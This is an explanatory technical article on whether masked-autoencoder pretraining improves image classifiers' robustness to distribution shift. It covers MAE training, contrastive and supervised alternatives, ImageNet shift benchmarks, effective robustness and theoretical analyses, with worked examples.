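# Does pretraining by image reconstruction make image classifiers more robust to distribution shift?

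## How reconstruction pretraining works and how robustness is measured

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "zebra" or "fire engine". Modern classifiers are neural networks, which engineers usually pretrain on a large collection of images and then adapt to a labelled task. Such a classifier does well on test images from the same source as its training images, but it often loses accuracy on images from another source, in another style or of worse quality. Researchers call this change in the images distribution shift, and they call a classifier robust if its accuracy holds up.

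Some pretraining methods use labels, some train the network to produce similar representations for two altered copies of the same image, and some train it to reconstruct hidden parts of an image. Does pretraining by reconstruction make classifiers more robust to distribution shift than the other methods do? If so, does the advantage remain after the later training on labelled data?

### The masked autoencoder

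The best-known form of reconstruction pretraining is the masked autoencoder (MAE). *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) builds it on the vision transformer (ViT), which cuts an image into patches, turns each patch into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks that update each vector using information from the others. The paper uses ViT-B, ViT-L and ViT-H, which have about 86, 304 and 632 million parameters respectively. For ViT-B and ViT-L, one training step works as follows.

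1. The program divides an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels.
2. It picks 147 of them (75%) at random, with equal chances for every position, and deletes them.
3. The encoder, which is the ViT itself, receives the remaining 49 patches and nothing else. Each patch carries a positional embedding, a set of numbers that marks its place in the grid.
4. The program puts the encoder's 49 output vectors back in their places and fills the 147 gaps with copies of a single learned vector, the mask token. It adds positional embeddings again, since the copies would otherwise be identical.
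5. The decoder, a much smaller transformer, processes all 196 vectors and outputs 768 numbers for each patch: three colour values for each of its 256 pixels.
6. The loss is the average of (predicted value − true value)² over the hidden patches only. Training adjusts encoder and decoder together to lower it.

After pretraining the engineers throw the decoder away and run the encoder on whole images.

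In the better of two variants the true values in step 6 are not the raw pixels. For each hidden patch the program computes the mean and the standard deviation of its pixels, subtracts the mean and divides by the deviation. The patch's overall brightness and contrast then drop out of the target, and its internal structure remains. With a ViT-L this raised ImageNet accuracy after fine-tuning from 84.9% to 85.4%. (ImageNet is the standard collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, and He and colleagues pretrained on its images without the labels.)

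Neighbouring patches of a photograph resemble each other, so a network can fill a small gap by extending nearby lines and textures, without recognising what the picture shows. Masking three quarters of the patches largely prevents this. BERT, the language model whose masking inspired the method, typically masks only 15% of its input. With a ViT-L, He et al. found that the accuracy of a linear classifier on the frozen encoder ranged from 54.6% at the worst masking ratio to 73.5% at 75%. The ratio mattered much less after fine-tuning the whole network, and anything from 40% to 80% worked well. He et al. hypothesise that inferring whole objects from scattered fragments makes the features useful.

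The decoder's depth also matters, because predicting pixels and recognising objects require different features. The linear classifier reached 65.5% accuracy with a one-block decoder and 73.5% with eight blocks. He and colleagues attribute the gap to the last layers of an autoencoder specialising in reconstruction. In their account, a deeper decoder takes over that work, which leaves the encoder's output more abstract. Fine-tuned accuracy hardly changed (84.8% against 84.9%), since fine-tuning can adapt the encoder's last layers to recognition.

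### Autoregressive, contrastive and supervised pretraining

An autoregressive image model also predicts content that it has not received, but it does so in a fixed order. A pixel-level model such as iGPT, which Mark Chen and colleagues published in 2020, lays the image out as one long sequence and predicts each pixel from all the pixels before it. The probability of the whole image is then a product,

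p(image) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

and the loss is the sum of −log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) over all pixels. Other models of this family predict a patch at a time. The task differs from the MAE's in one respect that could matter for the features: the pixel just before the target is always available, so a good deal of the loss can fall through local guessing, whereas random masking at 75% often leaves a patch with no visible neighbour to copy. Like the MAE's loss, the autoregressive loss has the image itself as its target and makes no use of altered copies.

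Contrastive pretraining has no pixel target at all. The program makes two altered copies, or views, of each image by random cropping, changes of colour and similar operations. It trains the network to give the two views similar feature vectors, and to give views of other images different ones. With s for the similarity of two vectors and τ for a constant that sharpens or softens the comparison, the usual loss for a view a with partner a′ is

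loss = −log [ exp(s(a, a′)/τ) / Σ exp(s(a, b)/τ) ],

where b runs over the partner and the views of other images. SimCLR and MoCo follow this pattern. BYOL and DINO, two close relatives, drop the comparison with other images and train one network to match the output of a slowly changing second one. In DINO, as Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, describe it, a student network receives small and large crops of an image and learns to match a teacher network that receives only the large ones.

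Methods such as SimCLR and BYOL depend heavily on how the training images are altered. He et al. cite an earlier finding that SimCLR lost 28 points of accuracy and BYOL lost 13 when cropping was the only alteration. The MAE did best with cropping alone. Adding colour changes lowered its linear-classifier accuracy from 73.5% to 71.9%, and with no alteration it still reached 65.7%. This difference complicates comparisons of robustness. If a network trained to treat recoloured copies as the same picture later copes well with odd lighting, that may be due to the alterations rather than the contrastive objective.

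Supervised pretraining uses labels from the start. The network outputs a probability for every class, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct class. Current recipes alter the images strongly. He and colleagues trained their supervised ViTs with RandAugment (random distortions such as rotation and changes of contrast), mixup (which blends two images and their labels), CutMix (which pastes a piece of one image into another) and label smoothing (which shifts a little of the target probability to the wrong classes). They fine-tuned the MAE with the same four techniques at the same strengths. The MAE classifier and its supervised counterpart have therefore both trained on distorted, labelled images, and they differ mainly in whether reconstruction pretraining came first and in how long the labelled training lasted. The fine-tuned ViT-L made 50 passes through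 the data, and the ViT-L that started from random weights made 200.

### From backbone to classifier

Unlike supervised training, reconstruction pretraining does not produce a classifier. The encoder of an MAE outputs feature vectors and its decoder outputs pixel values, so researchers must add a head, a small classifier, to the pretrained backbone and fit it with labelled images. Any accuracy figure, on ordinary or shifted data, therefore reflects both the pretraining and the particular labelled step used. In nearly all the experiments, the labelled images come from unshifted data.

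The lightest such step is the linear probe, which keeps the backbone's weights fixed. The score for class k is a weighted sum of the features z plus a constant, wₖ · z + bₖ, and training sets only wₖ and bₖ. The probe measures how well linear boundaries can separate the classes using these features. Partial fine-tuning trains the last few blocks of the backbone together with the head and keeps the earlier blocks fixed. Full fine-tuning trains everything, usually with smaller steps for the layers nearer the input; He and colleagues multiplied the step size by 0.75 for each layer further from the output.

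How much of the encoder is trained during evaluation can reverse the ranking of two pretraining methods. With a ViT-L, the MAE of He and colleagues reached 73.5% accuracy under a linear probe, 79.1% when half of the last block was also trained, and 81.0% when the whole block was. Training four or six blocks brought it close to the 84.9% it reached with full fine-tuning. MoCo v3, a contrastive method, did better than the MAE under the linear probe but worse at every other setting, trailing by 2.6 points when four blocks were trained. So the MAE's features contain plenty of class information, but a linear head cannot use all of it. Even without distribution shift, linear probes will therefore tend to favour contrastive pretraining over the MAE, and full fine-tuning will tend to do the opposite.

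Full fine-tuning further complicates the question because it changes the features whose robustness is being studied. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues, 2021) found that pretrained networks had extra robustness midway through fine-tuning and then gradually lost it.

### The shifted test sets

Most studies train the classifier on ImageNet and then test it, without further training, on other datasets that share ImageNet's labels. Clean accuracy is the accuracy on ImageNet's validation images, and shifted accuracy is the accuracy on each of the other datasets.

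- ImageNet-V2 holds 10,000 new photographs. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated the original collection procedure as closely as they could, and accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 points.
- ImageNet-A holds 7,500 photographs from 200 classes, all of which a standard network misclassified. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, assembled it.
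- ImageNet-R holds 30,000 renditions of objects from 200 classes: paintings, embroidery, toys, tattoos. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, point out that ImageNet's own annotators had instructions to exclude such pictures.
- ImageNet-Sketch, from *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019), holds 50,000 sketches, 50 for each of the 1,000 classes.
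- ImageNet-C applies 15 digital corruptions (kinds of noise, blur, weather and compression), each at five strengths, to ImageNet's validation images. It comes from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*.
- *ObjectNet* shows objects against random backgrounds, at random rotations and from random viewpoints. It shares 113 classes with ImageNet.

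Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-A from images that ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, misclassified, and this affects every result on the dataset. They downloaded images of the 200 classes from iNaturalist, Flickr and other sites and ran two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of each image. They deleted an image if either version classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. They then kept at most 15 images for each type of confusion, such as Persian cat for lynx, and selected clear images of a single object by hand. Of 81,413 dragonfly images, 8,925 remained after the filter, 1,452 after the limit on repeated confusions, and 80 after the selection by hand. The team's graduate students still classified about 90% of the final images correctly.

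A ResNet-50 thus scores close to zero on ImageNet-A by construction. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) plotted many models' ImageNet-A accuracy against their clean accuracy and found a sharp bend at the ResNet-50's clean accuracy. Models below that point stayed near chance, which is 0.5% with 200 classes. Above it, each additional point of clean accuracy brought at least eight points on ImageNet-A. A 20-point gain on ImageNet-A can therefore accompany a gain of two or three points on ordinary ImageNet, which makes the improvement look much larger than it is.

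Unlike the other test sets, ImageNet-C consists of existing images degraded by a program, and researchers disagree about how well such tests measure robustness to real shifts. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models and found that extra robustness to corruptions correlated only weakly (0.24) with extra robustness on ImageNet-V2. Hendrycks and colleagues object that methods from the corruption literature also help with some real shifts. They cut a ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-R from 63.9% to 53.2% by strongly altering the training images. However, none of the alterations they tried helped much on photographs of shopfronts from a new country. Both findings fit the view that robustness to texture and style is separate from robustness to place, and that an advantage on one test set needs confirming on the others.

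Three further datasets come from *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of distribution shifts that arise in practice. Camelyon17 contains small patches of tissue slides, which the classifier labels as tumour or no tumour, and its test slides come from a hospital that contributed no training data. FMoW contains satellite images in 62 categories of building and land use. Its training images date from 2002 to 2013 and its test images from 2016 to 2018, and the score is accuracy in the worst-performing region. iWildCam contains photographs of 182 animal species from automatic cameras, and the test cameras are in locations not used for training. iWildCam scores from different papers are not always comparable. *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) reports macro F1, which scores each species on both missed animals and false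 alarms and then averages over species, while Singh and colleagues use accuracy averaged over species.

### Accuracy drop and corruption error

The simplest measure of robustness is the accuracy drop, which is accuracy on clean images minus accuracy on shifted images. When a shifted test set covers only some of ImageNet's classes, clean accuracy has to be measured on the same classes. A ResNet-50 misclassifies 23.9% of ImageNet's validation images when it chooses among all 1,000 classes, but only 7.9% when the task is limited to the 200 classes of ImageNet-R. Comparing its accuracy on ImageNet-R with its 1,000-class clean accuracy would understate the drop by 16 percentage points.

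For ImageNet-C the usual figure is the mean corruption error (mCE). Let E(s, c) be a classifier's error rate on corruption c at strength s. Hendrycks and Dietterich add up its errors over the five strengths and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an early network that serves as the yardstick:

CE(c) = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c).

The mCE is the average of the 15 values of CE(c), in percent. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, a ResNet-50 scores 76.7, and lower is better. Dividing by AlexNet's error keeps the hardest corruptions from dominating the average, but mCE still depends on clean accuracy, because a network that makes fewer mistakes everywhere also makes fewer on corrupted images. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also define a relative mCE, which subtracts the clean error from every term in the numerator and denominator. From AlexNet to ResNet, mCE improved greatly, but relative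 mCE did not improve and may have become slightly worse.

Colour alteration in contrastive pretraining and RandAugment in supervised recipes both change brightness and contrast, which are among the 15 corruptions. A low mCE can therefore partly reflect training on similar changes.

### The line between clean and shifted accuracy

Clean accuracy gets in the way of every comparison because it predicts shifted accuracy so well. Recht and colleagues found that across their ImageNet models

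accuracy on ImageNet-V2 = 1.11 × clean accuracy − 20.2 points.

The line relating ImageNet-V2 accuracy to clean accuracy has a slope above one, so models with higher clean accuracy lose fewer points under the shift without having any special robustness. He et al. report clean accuracies of 85.9% for a fine-tuned MAE and 82.6% for a supervised network, both ViT-L. If the line held for these two models, the MAE would lead by about 3.7 points on ImageNet-V2 through its clean accuracy alone. He et al. also report accuracies and mCE on four shifted sets, where the largest MAE leads by wide margins, but they do not correct for clean accuracy.

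Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested how far the pattern extends with more than 3,000 trained models. After they rescaled the accuracies to stretch the ends of the range, a straight line explained 99.6% of the variation among 219 models on ImageNet-V2 and 98.4% among 162 models on FMoW. Old methods such as nearest neighbours lay on the same lines as deep networks. In their experiments, changing a model's size, training length or amount of training data moved it only along the line.

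Effective robustness, which Taori and colleagues introduced, is a model's distance from that line. Its computation takes a reference set of ordinary models and starts from their clean and shifted accuracies. Each accuracy a goes through the logit function, logit(a) = ln(a / (1 − a)), which turns 50% into 0 and 90% into about 2.2. A least-squares fit then gives the slope w and the intercept b of

logit(shifted accuracy) = w · logit(clean accuracy) + b.

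For any clean accuracy x, the predicted shifted accuracy β(x) is the line's value converted back into a percentage. The effective robustness of a model with clean accuracy x is its actual shifted accuracy minus β(x), in percentage points, so a model on the line has an effective robustness of zero.

An invented example shows what the drop alone conceals. Suppose the fit gives w = 0.5 and b = −0.5, and two models have these results:

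| | Clean accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Drop | Predicted by the line | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 41% | 19 | 42.6% | −1.6 |
| Model B | 90% | 68% | 22 | 64.5% | +3.5 |

Model A has the smaller drop, partly because its clean accuracy was lower to begin with. It is still the worse model, because its accuracy on the shifted set is 27 percentage points lower than the other model's and also lower than that of ordinary models with the same clean accuracy.

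A classifier's gap between clean and shifted error can shrink even as it gets worse on shifted images. In the ImageNet-R study, adversarial training, which trains a network on images with deliberately misleading small changes, narrowed a network's gap from 56.0 to 43.5 percentage points. But the network's error on ImageNet-R rose from 63.9% to 68.6%, because its clean error more than tripled. Effective robustness can also mislead, since a method can raise a model above the trend line for standard models while lowering both its clean and shifted accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore also measure relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy when the method is applied to the same model. They count a method as useful only if both measures are positive.

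Differences in effective robustness are usually small. Among the accurate models that Taori and colleagues collected, those with the highest effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 were trained on far more data than ImageNet provides, yet they were only 1.1 to 2.1 points above the line. With 10,000 test images, chance alone can move a measured accuracy by about a point either way, so a half-point difference on ImageNet-V2 means little.

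Effective robustness also depends on the models used to fit the line. Taori and colleagues used 78 networks with standard ImageNet training, from AlexNet to EfficientNet. For ImageNet, Singh and colleagues used networks pretrained with SwAV, DINO and MSN, label-free methods that match altered views of an image. An MAE could therefore lie above the first line but on the second.

For some shifts, the line depends on how the models were trained, or there is barely a line at all. On iWildCam, Miller and colleagues found that networks pretrained on ImageNet follow a different line from networks that start from random weights, so pretraining of any kind changes the baseline there. On Camelyon17 they found hardly any line. Models with 95% clean accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on slides from the unseen hospital, and averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove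 the scatter. Effective robustness means little on such a dataset, so comparisons of two pretraining methods have to use shifted accuracy over many runs.

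## Theoretical reasons to expect an advantage, and reasons to doubt it

To stay accurate after a shift, a classifier needs features that still indicate the class and a head that uses those features. The arguments for reconstruction pretraining are mostly about the features, while the arguments against it concern both, because a backbone can contain the right information without the head using it. Most of the mathematical results are for linear networks, which researchers can solve exactly, so they suggest what to expect from real image classifiers but don't guarantee it.

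### The input-driven argument

Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022), in *How Robust Is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?*, expect networks trained without labels to depend less on shortcuts, the features that predict the label only in the training data. Suppose two features of an image predict the class equally well in the training data. A network trained on labels can reduce its loss with either one, and nothing then pushes it to learn the other. If the feature it learned stops predicting the class after the shift, the network fails. Training without labels is instead "input-driven", meaning that the representation has to carry as much information about the image as possible, whatever the label.

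An invented example makes this concrete. Each image has a colour and a shape, both numbers, and its label y is +1 or −1. In the training images colour is 3y and shape is y. After the shift, shape still equals y, but colour is +3 or −3 at random. Every training image is the pair (3, 1) multiplied by y, so if a linear classifier starts from zero, each training step changes its two weights in the ratio 3 to 1. It ends up with a multiple of the score 3·colour + shape. Training images score 10 or −10 and the classifier gets all of them right. After the shift there are four equally common kinds of image:

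| Shape (the true label) | Colour | Score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +3 | 10 | +1, right |
| +1 | −3 | −8 | −1, wrong |
| −1 | +3 | 8 | +1, wrong |
| −1 | −3 | −10 | −1, right |

The sign of the score follows the colour, and accuracy falls to 50%.

Suppose an engineer fits a new linear head on labelled images from after the shift, but the backbone outputs only this one score. A linear head on a single number is a threshold. The scores −10, −8, 8 and 10 belong to shapes −1, +1, −1 and +1, so no threshold recovers shape, and the best one correctly classifies three of the four kinds of image. Noise in the colour would blur the difference between 8 and 10 and push accuracy back towards 50%. A backbone that reconstructs the image from two numbers can keep colour and shape separate, and a new head that uses only shape then classifies every image correctly.

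However, colour and shape never vary separately in the training images, so the single number y is enough to reconstruct both. Pretraining a network to reconstruct only these images therefore does no more than supervised training to make it represent colour and shape separately. The argument requires pretraining images in which the two features vary separately, or at least in which shape varies within a class. Shape usually does vary within a class in photographs. Two dogs differ in outline and posture, for example, and a network can ignore those differences when it predicts the label but not when it predicts pixels.

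The argument is also not specific to reconstruction. Shi and colleagues count contrastive methods as input-driven along with autoencoders. Yet contrastive pretraining teaches a network to ignore whatever the image alterations change. If the alterations include random recolouring, the network has a reason to ignore colour, which would help in the example but hurt when telling ripe fruit from unripe.

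### What unlabelled images reveal about the class

Representing everything in an image is useful for classification only if the structure of the images is related to the classes. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) gives a reason to expect that it is. Let X be the input and Y the output a program must predict. In some tasks X causes Y. The paper's example is predicting how a cell splices a genetic sequence, where the splicing machinery works the same way whatever sequence it receives. In such tasks the distribution of inputs, P(X), contains no information about the rule P(Y|X), so extra unlabeled inputs cannot improve an estimate of the rule.

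In handwritten digit recognition, by contrast, the class causes the input, because a person's intention to write a 7 causes the movements that produce the image. Here the stable mechanism is P(X|Y), which generates images from classes. P(X) is a mixture of what that mechanism produces for each class, so images may form clusters that match the classes. P(X) and P(Y|X) then carry information about each other, and unlabelled images can help. Schölkopf and colleagues call predicting a cause from its effect anticausal prediction. They offer no theorems showing that unlabelled data helps in this setting, but they found support for the claim when they re-examined results from three earlier studies of learning with additional unlabelled data.

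The argument assumes that no hidden factor influences both class and image, and that the mechanism is independent of how common each class is. The first assumption is doubtful for photographs, because where the photographer stands affects both which animal appears and what is behind it. The causal direction is also less clear for ImageNet than for digits, because the animal causes the picture, but the recorded label comes from annotators who looked at the picture.

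Even where the assumptions hold, they support unlabelled pretraining better than they support robustness. By Bayes' rule,

P(Y|X) = P(X|Y) · P(Y) / P(X),

so the right answer for an image depends on how common the classes are. Take a scrawl that a writer of 1s and a writer of 7s would produce equally often. The probability that it is a 7 is 50% if the two digits are equally common and 90% if 7s are nine times as common. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) draws the general consequence that only in the causal direction should one expect P(Y|X) to stay the same when the inputs change. Anticausal tasks, where unlabelled data help, therefore come without that protection. A shift from photographs to sketches goes further and changes P(X|Y) itself, which the argument takes to be fixed.

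### The variance objection

The input-driven argument assumes that the representation can store everything in the image. Real representations have limited capacity, and squared pixel error determines what they keep. In the colour-and-shape example, suppose that colour (+3 or −3) and shape (+1 or −1) vary independently in the pretraining images, and that the autoencoder can keep only one number per image. The average squared error is 9 (the variance of colour) if it keeps shape and 1 if it keeps colour, so training will make it keep colour. In general, a linear autoencoder that compresses images to k numbers keeps the k directions with the most variance, as principal component analysis (PCA) does.

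Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, argue that in natural images these high-variance directions are largely the wrong ones for recognition. They sorted the directions of TinyImagenet, a reduced version of ImageNet, by variance and trained a small convolutional network on images restricted to some of these directions. With the top directions, which hold 90% of the pixel variance, the network reached 45% test accuracy. With the bottom directions, which overlap slightly with the top set and hold only 20% of the variance, it reached 55%. The mismatch between reconstruction and classification was small for images without a background, where a code about a fifth the size of the input was enough for both. It grew with busier backgrounds, higher resolution and finer classes.

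Balestriero and LeCun add two further problems. First, autoencoders learn the low-variance directions last, and exponentially more slowly, because the variance of natural images falls off so steeply from one direction to the next, which would explain why masked autoencoders need such long training. Second, reconstruction error is a poor guide to the quality of the features. Balestriero and LeCun trained pairs of autoencoders on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, adding a classification loss to one autoencoder in each pair. At the same reconstruction error on training and test images, classification accuracy ranged from 50% to almost 90%.

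Esser, Fleissner and Ghoshdastidar (2025), in *Theoretical Foundations of Representation Learning using Unlabeled Data*, give a small example in which a linear classifier gets 15 labelled points. The two classes are intersecting discs in three-dimensional space. As the number of unlabelled points increased from 10 to 1,000, features from kernel PCA, a nonlinear form of PCA, did not become more informative, whereas features from VICReg, a relative of contrastive learning, improved and nearly separated the discs.

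All these results are about accuracy on unshifted data. Robustness depends on whether a shift also disrupts the high-variance features. Lighting, dominant colour and background fill many pixels and are plausible shortcuts, so the objection has force for them. It would have less force for a shortcut made of fine texture, which accounts for little pixel variance. The critics also disagree about which details take up an autoencoder's capacity. Shi and colleagues found that older autoencoders did poorly on satellite images, and they believe that the reconstruction objective wastes capacity on high-frequency detail (fine, rapidly changing patterns). But most of the variance in natural images lies in slow changes across the picture, and on Balestriero and LeCun's account an autoencoder would learn the fine patterns last. Settling this disagreement requires measurements on trained networks.

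### What masking changes

Plain reconstruction and masked reconstruction differ in one important way: a masked autoencoder has to predict a hidden patch from the other patches. Medina Moreira, Bardone and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Hidden Advantage of Mask Resampling*, show that this weakens the variance objection considerably. They study an autoencoder that keeps one number per input. Let r be the direction it keeps, Σ the table of variances and covariances of the input coordinates, and ρ the fraction of coordinates that the program hides. The part of the loss that favours one direction over another contains the term

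- rᵀ Σ r without masking,
- ρ(1 − ρ) · rᵀ (Σ − diag Σ) r with masking,

and a larger value means a lower loss. Subtracting diag Σ removes each coordinate's own variance and leaves only what the coordinates have in common.

In an example with three pixels, two show the same signal, with variance 1, and the third is pure noise, with variance 9. Without masking, keeping the noisy pixel scores 9 and keeping the average direction of the two related pixels scores 2, so the network keeps the noise. With masking, the noisy pixel scores 0, because no visible pixel helps to predict it, and the related pair scores 1, so the network keeps the pair. Both masked scores are multiplied by ρ(1 − ρ).

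Medina Moreira and colleagues then prove that masked linear reconstruction can succeed where PCA fails, on data in which one shared feature runs through all coordinates and the noise level varies by coordinate. With enough samples per coordinate, masked linear reconstruction finds a direction that overlaps with the shared feature. Under further conditions on the noise, PCA's overlap with the feature shrinks to zero as the data grow, no matter how many samples there are per coordinate. The advantage comes from the uneven noise. They calculate that masking and PCA have the same threshold for success when every coordinate is equally noisy.

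The noise in this model is independent across coordinates, but irrelevant content in photographs usually is not. Water behind a bird, for example, covers many patches, and the visible patches predict the hidden ones well. Masking therefore removes the incentive to store isolated noise but not the incentive to store a background, which is the more likely shortcut. Balestriero and LeCun also found in their linear analysis that the benefit of masking depends on the dataset and the size of the masked patches. Masking helped on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, and mostly hurt on images of Arabic digits, where reconstruction and classification already relied on similar features.

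In *Understanding Masked Autoencoders via Hierarchical Latent Variable Models*, Kong, Ma and colleagues (2023) model an image as generated by a hierarchy of latent variables. High-level variables, such as the kind of object and its contour, generate lower-level ones such as texture, and these generate the pixels, with new random detail added at each step. For any given mask, there is a smallest set of variables, c, that accounts for everything the visible and masked parts share. Kong and colleagues prove that the encoder of a masked autoencoder recovers all of c, up to a one-to-one relabelling. The proof assumes that each generating step is invertible, that there are no direct links between pixels, and that the encoder and decoder have a suitably invertible form.

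The masking ratio determines how high in the hierarchy c, the information shared by the visible and hidden patches, lies. If only one small patch on a dog's flank is hidden, c consists of fur texture. If almost everything is hidden, the few visible patches again share only low-level information with the rest. c includes high-level variables only at ratios between these extremes, and only if the mask happens to fit the structure of the image. Kong and colleagues think contrastive pretraining captures these variables more easily, because the way it alters images encodes prior knowledge about what does not matter.

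They tested this by pretraining a ViT-B at several masking ratios and fitting a linear probe on ImageNet. The accuracies (in percent) were:

| Masking ratio | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47.5 | 34.7 | 14.6 | 7.3 |
| 50% | 60.1 | 46.7 | 22.4 | 12.6 |
| 75% | 67.4 | 54.2 | 25.2 | 15.5 |
| 90% | 63.0 | 49.5 | 19.1 | 10.5 |

Kong and colleagues conclude that a masking ratio of 75% gives better robustness, but differences in clean accuracy explain much of the pattern. The line that Recht and colleagues fitted to predict ImageNet-V2 accuracy from clean accuracy gives 54.6% for the network with 75% masking, almost exactly what it scored, and is within half a point for 50% and 90%. The 90% network has higher clean accuracy than the 50% network but does worse on renditions and sketches, where familiar textures are missing. Under the theory,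 extreme masking should leave the network with low-level features, which would explain this result where clean accuracy cannot. The table has only one network for each ratio, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

Some theorists consider masked autoencoders closer to contrastive learning than their pixel loss would suggest. *Robust Representation Learning in Masked Autoencoders* (2026) describes two such analyses. One interprets masked prediction as a comparison between two views of an image, making the masked autoencoder a special case of contrastive learning whose features do not change when part of the object is covered. On this view, masked autoencoders should cope well with occlusion, but their training does not prepare them for unusual colours or blur.

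### When irrelevant variation is strong

Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, derive a condition for choosing between reconstruction and joint embedding, their name for contrastive pretraining and its relatives. Their data contain important features and irrelevant features that vary independently of the important ones. Pretraining adds random noise to each image. Part of this noise is general, and part copies the pattern of the irrelevant features with strength α, so in the direction of an irrelevant feature with variance g, the copied part has variance α²g. They ask how large α must be for a linear encoder, given unlimited data, to end up the same as if the irrelevant features were absent.

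Let s be the variance of an important feature, and let t be the variance of the general noise in a given direction. Define η² as the smallest value of s²/(s + t) among the important features, and δ as the smallest value of s/(s + t). The encoder drops the irrelevant features if and only if, for every one of them,

- α² > g/η² − t/g − 1 under reconstruction,
- α² > (1 − δ)/δ − t/g under joint embedding.

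Reconstruction needs a smaller α than joint embedding if every irrelevant feature has a variance below η²/δ, and a larger α if every one has a variance above it. With a single important feature, the general noise cancels out of this ratio, and η²/δ equals s, the variance of that feature. Reconstruction is then preferable when the irrelevant features vary less than the important one, and joint embedding when they vary more.

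Suppose colour varies independently of shape, colour is irrelevant with g = 9, shape is important with s = 1, and there is no general noise. For the encoder to give shape priority, reconstruction requires α² > 9/1 − 1 = 8, which means adding colour noise with a variance above 72, or eight times the variance of colour itself. Joint embedding requires only α > 0. The requirements differ because linear reconstruction ranks features by size, and noise reduces the weight of colour only from 9 to 9/(1 + α²). Joint embedding ranks features by the share of their variance that two altered copies have in common, which is 1 for shape and 1/(1 + α²) for colour, however strongly colour varies.

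The same calculation explains why, as Balestriero and LeCun proved, adding equal Gaussian noise in every direction does not help a linear reconstruction network. Equal noise shrinks all the features but leaves their order unchanged. To help, the noise has to target the irrelevant features, and an engineer often does not know which they are. Joint embedding, meanwhile, cannot distinguish colour from shape at all when α is zero and there is no other noise. For this reason, Van Assel and colleagues recommend reconstruction when irrelevant variation is weak and nobody knows which alterations would help.

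Supervised learning is not subject to the condition in their model. With enough labelled data, it learns the important features regardless of the noise, but this depends on the irrelevant features varying among images with the same label. Colour does not vary this way in the biased training set of the colour-and-shape example, where every image with label +1 has colour +3, and more images of the same kind would not change that.

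Van Assel and colleagues also compared deep networks, using linear probes on images with three kinds of corruption. Between the mildest and the most severe corruption, accuracy fell by an average of 25.1% of its value for an MAE, 10.5% for DINO and 12.4% for BYOL. The MAE's larger drop agrees with the theory, but the comparison has several confounds. Linear probes put masked autoencoders at a disadvantage even on clean images, and the BYOL network was a ResNet while the others were transformers. The usual recipes for DINO and BYOL also blur and recolour the training images, so in the theory's terms these two methods had a larger α for some of the corruptions.

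### From features to a finished classifier

Suppose reconstruction works as its supporters hope, and the backbone outputs colour and shape as two separate numbers. An engineer then fits a linear head on the original training images, where colour is 3y and shape is y. This is the same problem the supervised classifier was trained on, and from a start at zero the head reaches the same solution, 3·colour + shape. Its accuracy after the shift is the same 50%, even though the backbone has kept the shape. Only labelled images that break the link between colour and label would train the head to rely on shape. Shi and colleagues therefore fit their heads on a small number of shifted images, so their experiments test the features, not a classifier built using only labels from unshifted images.

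Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, prove a general version for logistic regression, a linear classifier trained with the usual classification loss. Let W be the set of all directions in which the training inputs vary. If the loss has a minimum, gradient descent with a suitable step size ends at the weights

final weights = (a part fixed by the training data, inside W) + (the part of the initial weights perpendicular to W).

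Pretraining affects the classifier only through its initial weights, so it can change how the classifier treats inputs outside W but not inputs inside W.

In the example the training images vary only along the direction (3, 1), so a preference for shape in the initial weights would partly survive, in the perpendicular direction (1, −3). But the example has no wrongly labelled images, so its loss has no minimum. Training can always lower the loss a little by increasing the weights along (3, 1), and the surviving preference matters less the longer training lasts. If colour were linked more loosely to the label, as with most real shortcuts, none of the preference would survive. For example, if one training image in ten had the "wrong" colour, the images would vary in both directions and W would cover the whole plane. Given a few label errors, so that a minimum exists, the training data alone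 would then determine both weights.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues draw a rule of thumb from the theorem that pretraining helps a classifier with kinds of input missing from its labelled data, but does not correct a bias within those data. They tested it on modified versions of ImageNet with two fine-tuned vision transformers, one pretrained on images with captions (CLIP) and one on class labels (AugReg). Effective robustness was close to zero when a coloured tint was correlated with the label in training but not in testing, and substantial when random tints appeared only in testing. Neither network was pretrained by reconstruction, but the theorem does not depend on how the initial weights were obtained, so the rule should also apply to a masked autoencoder.

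The theory favours features learned by reconstruction over those learned by supervised pretraining when a shortcut is so reliable that a network trained on labels need learn nothing else. This advantage requires pretraining images in which the shortcut and the object vary separately, and a classification head that can learn from shifted examples. Reconstruction should do worse than contrastive pretraining when backgrounds or lighting vary strongly and the contrastive alterations cover that variation. It may do better when the alterations do not cover it.

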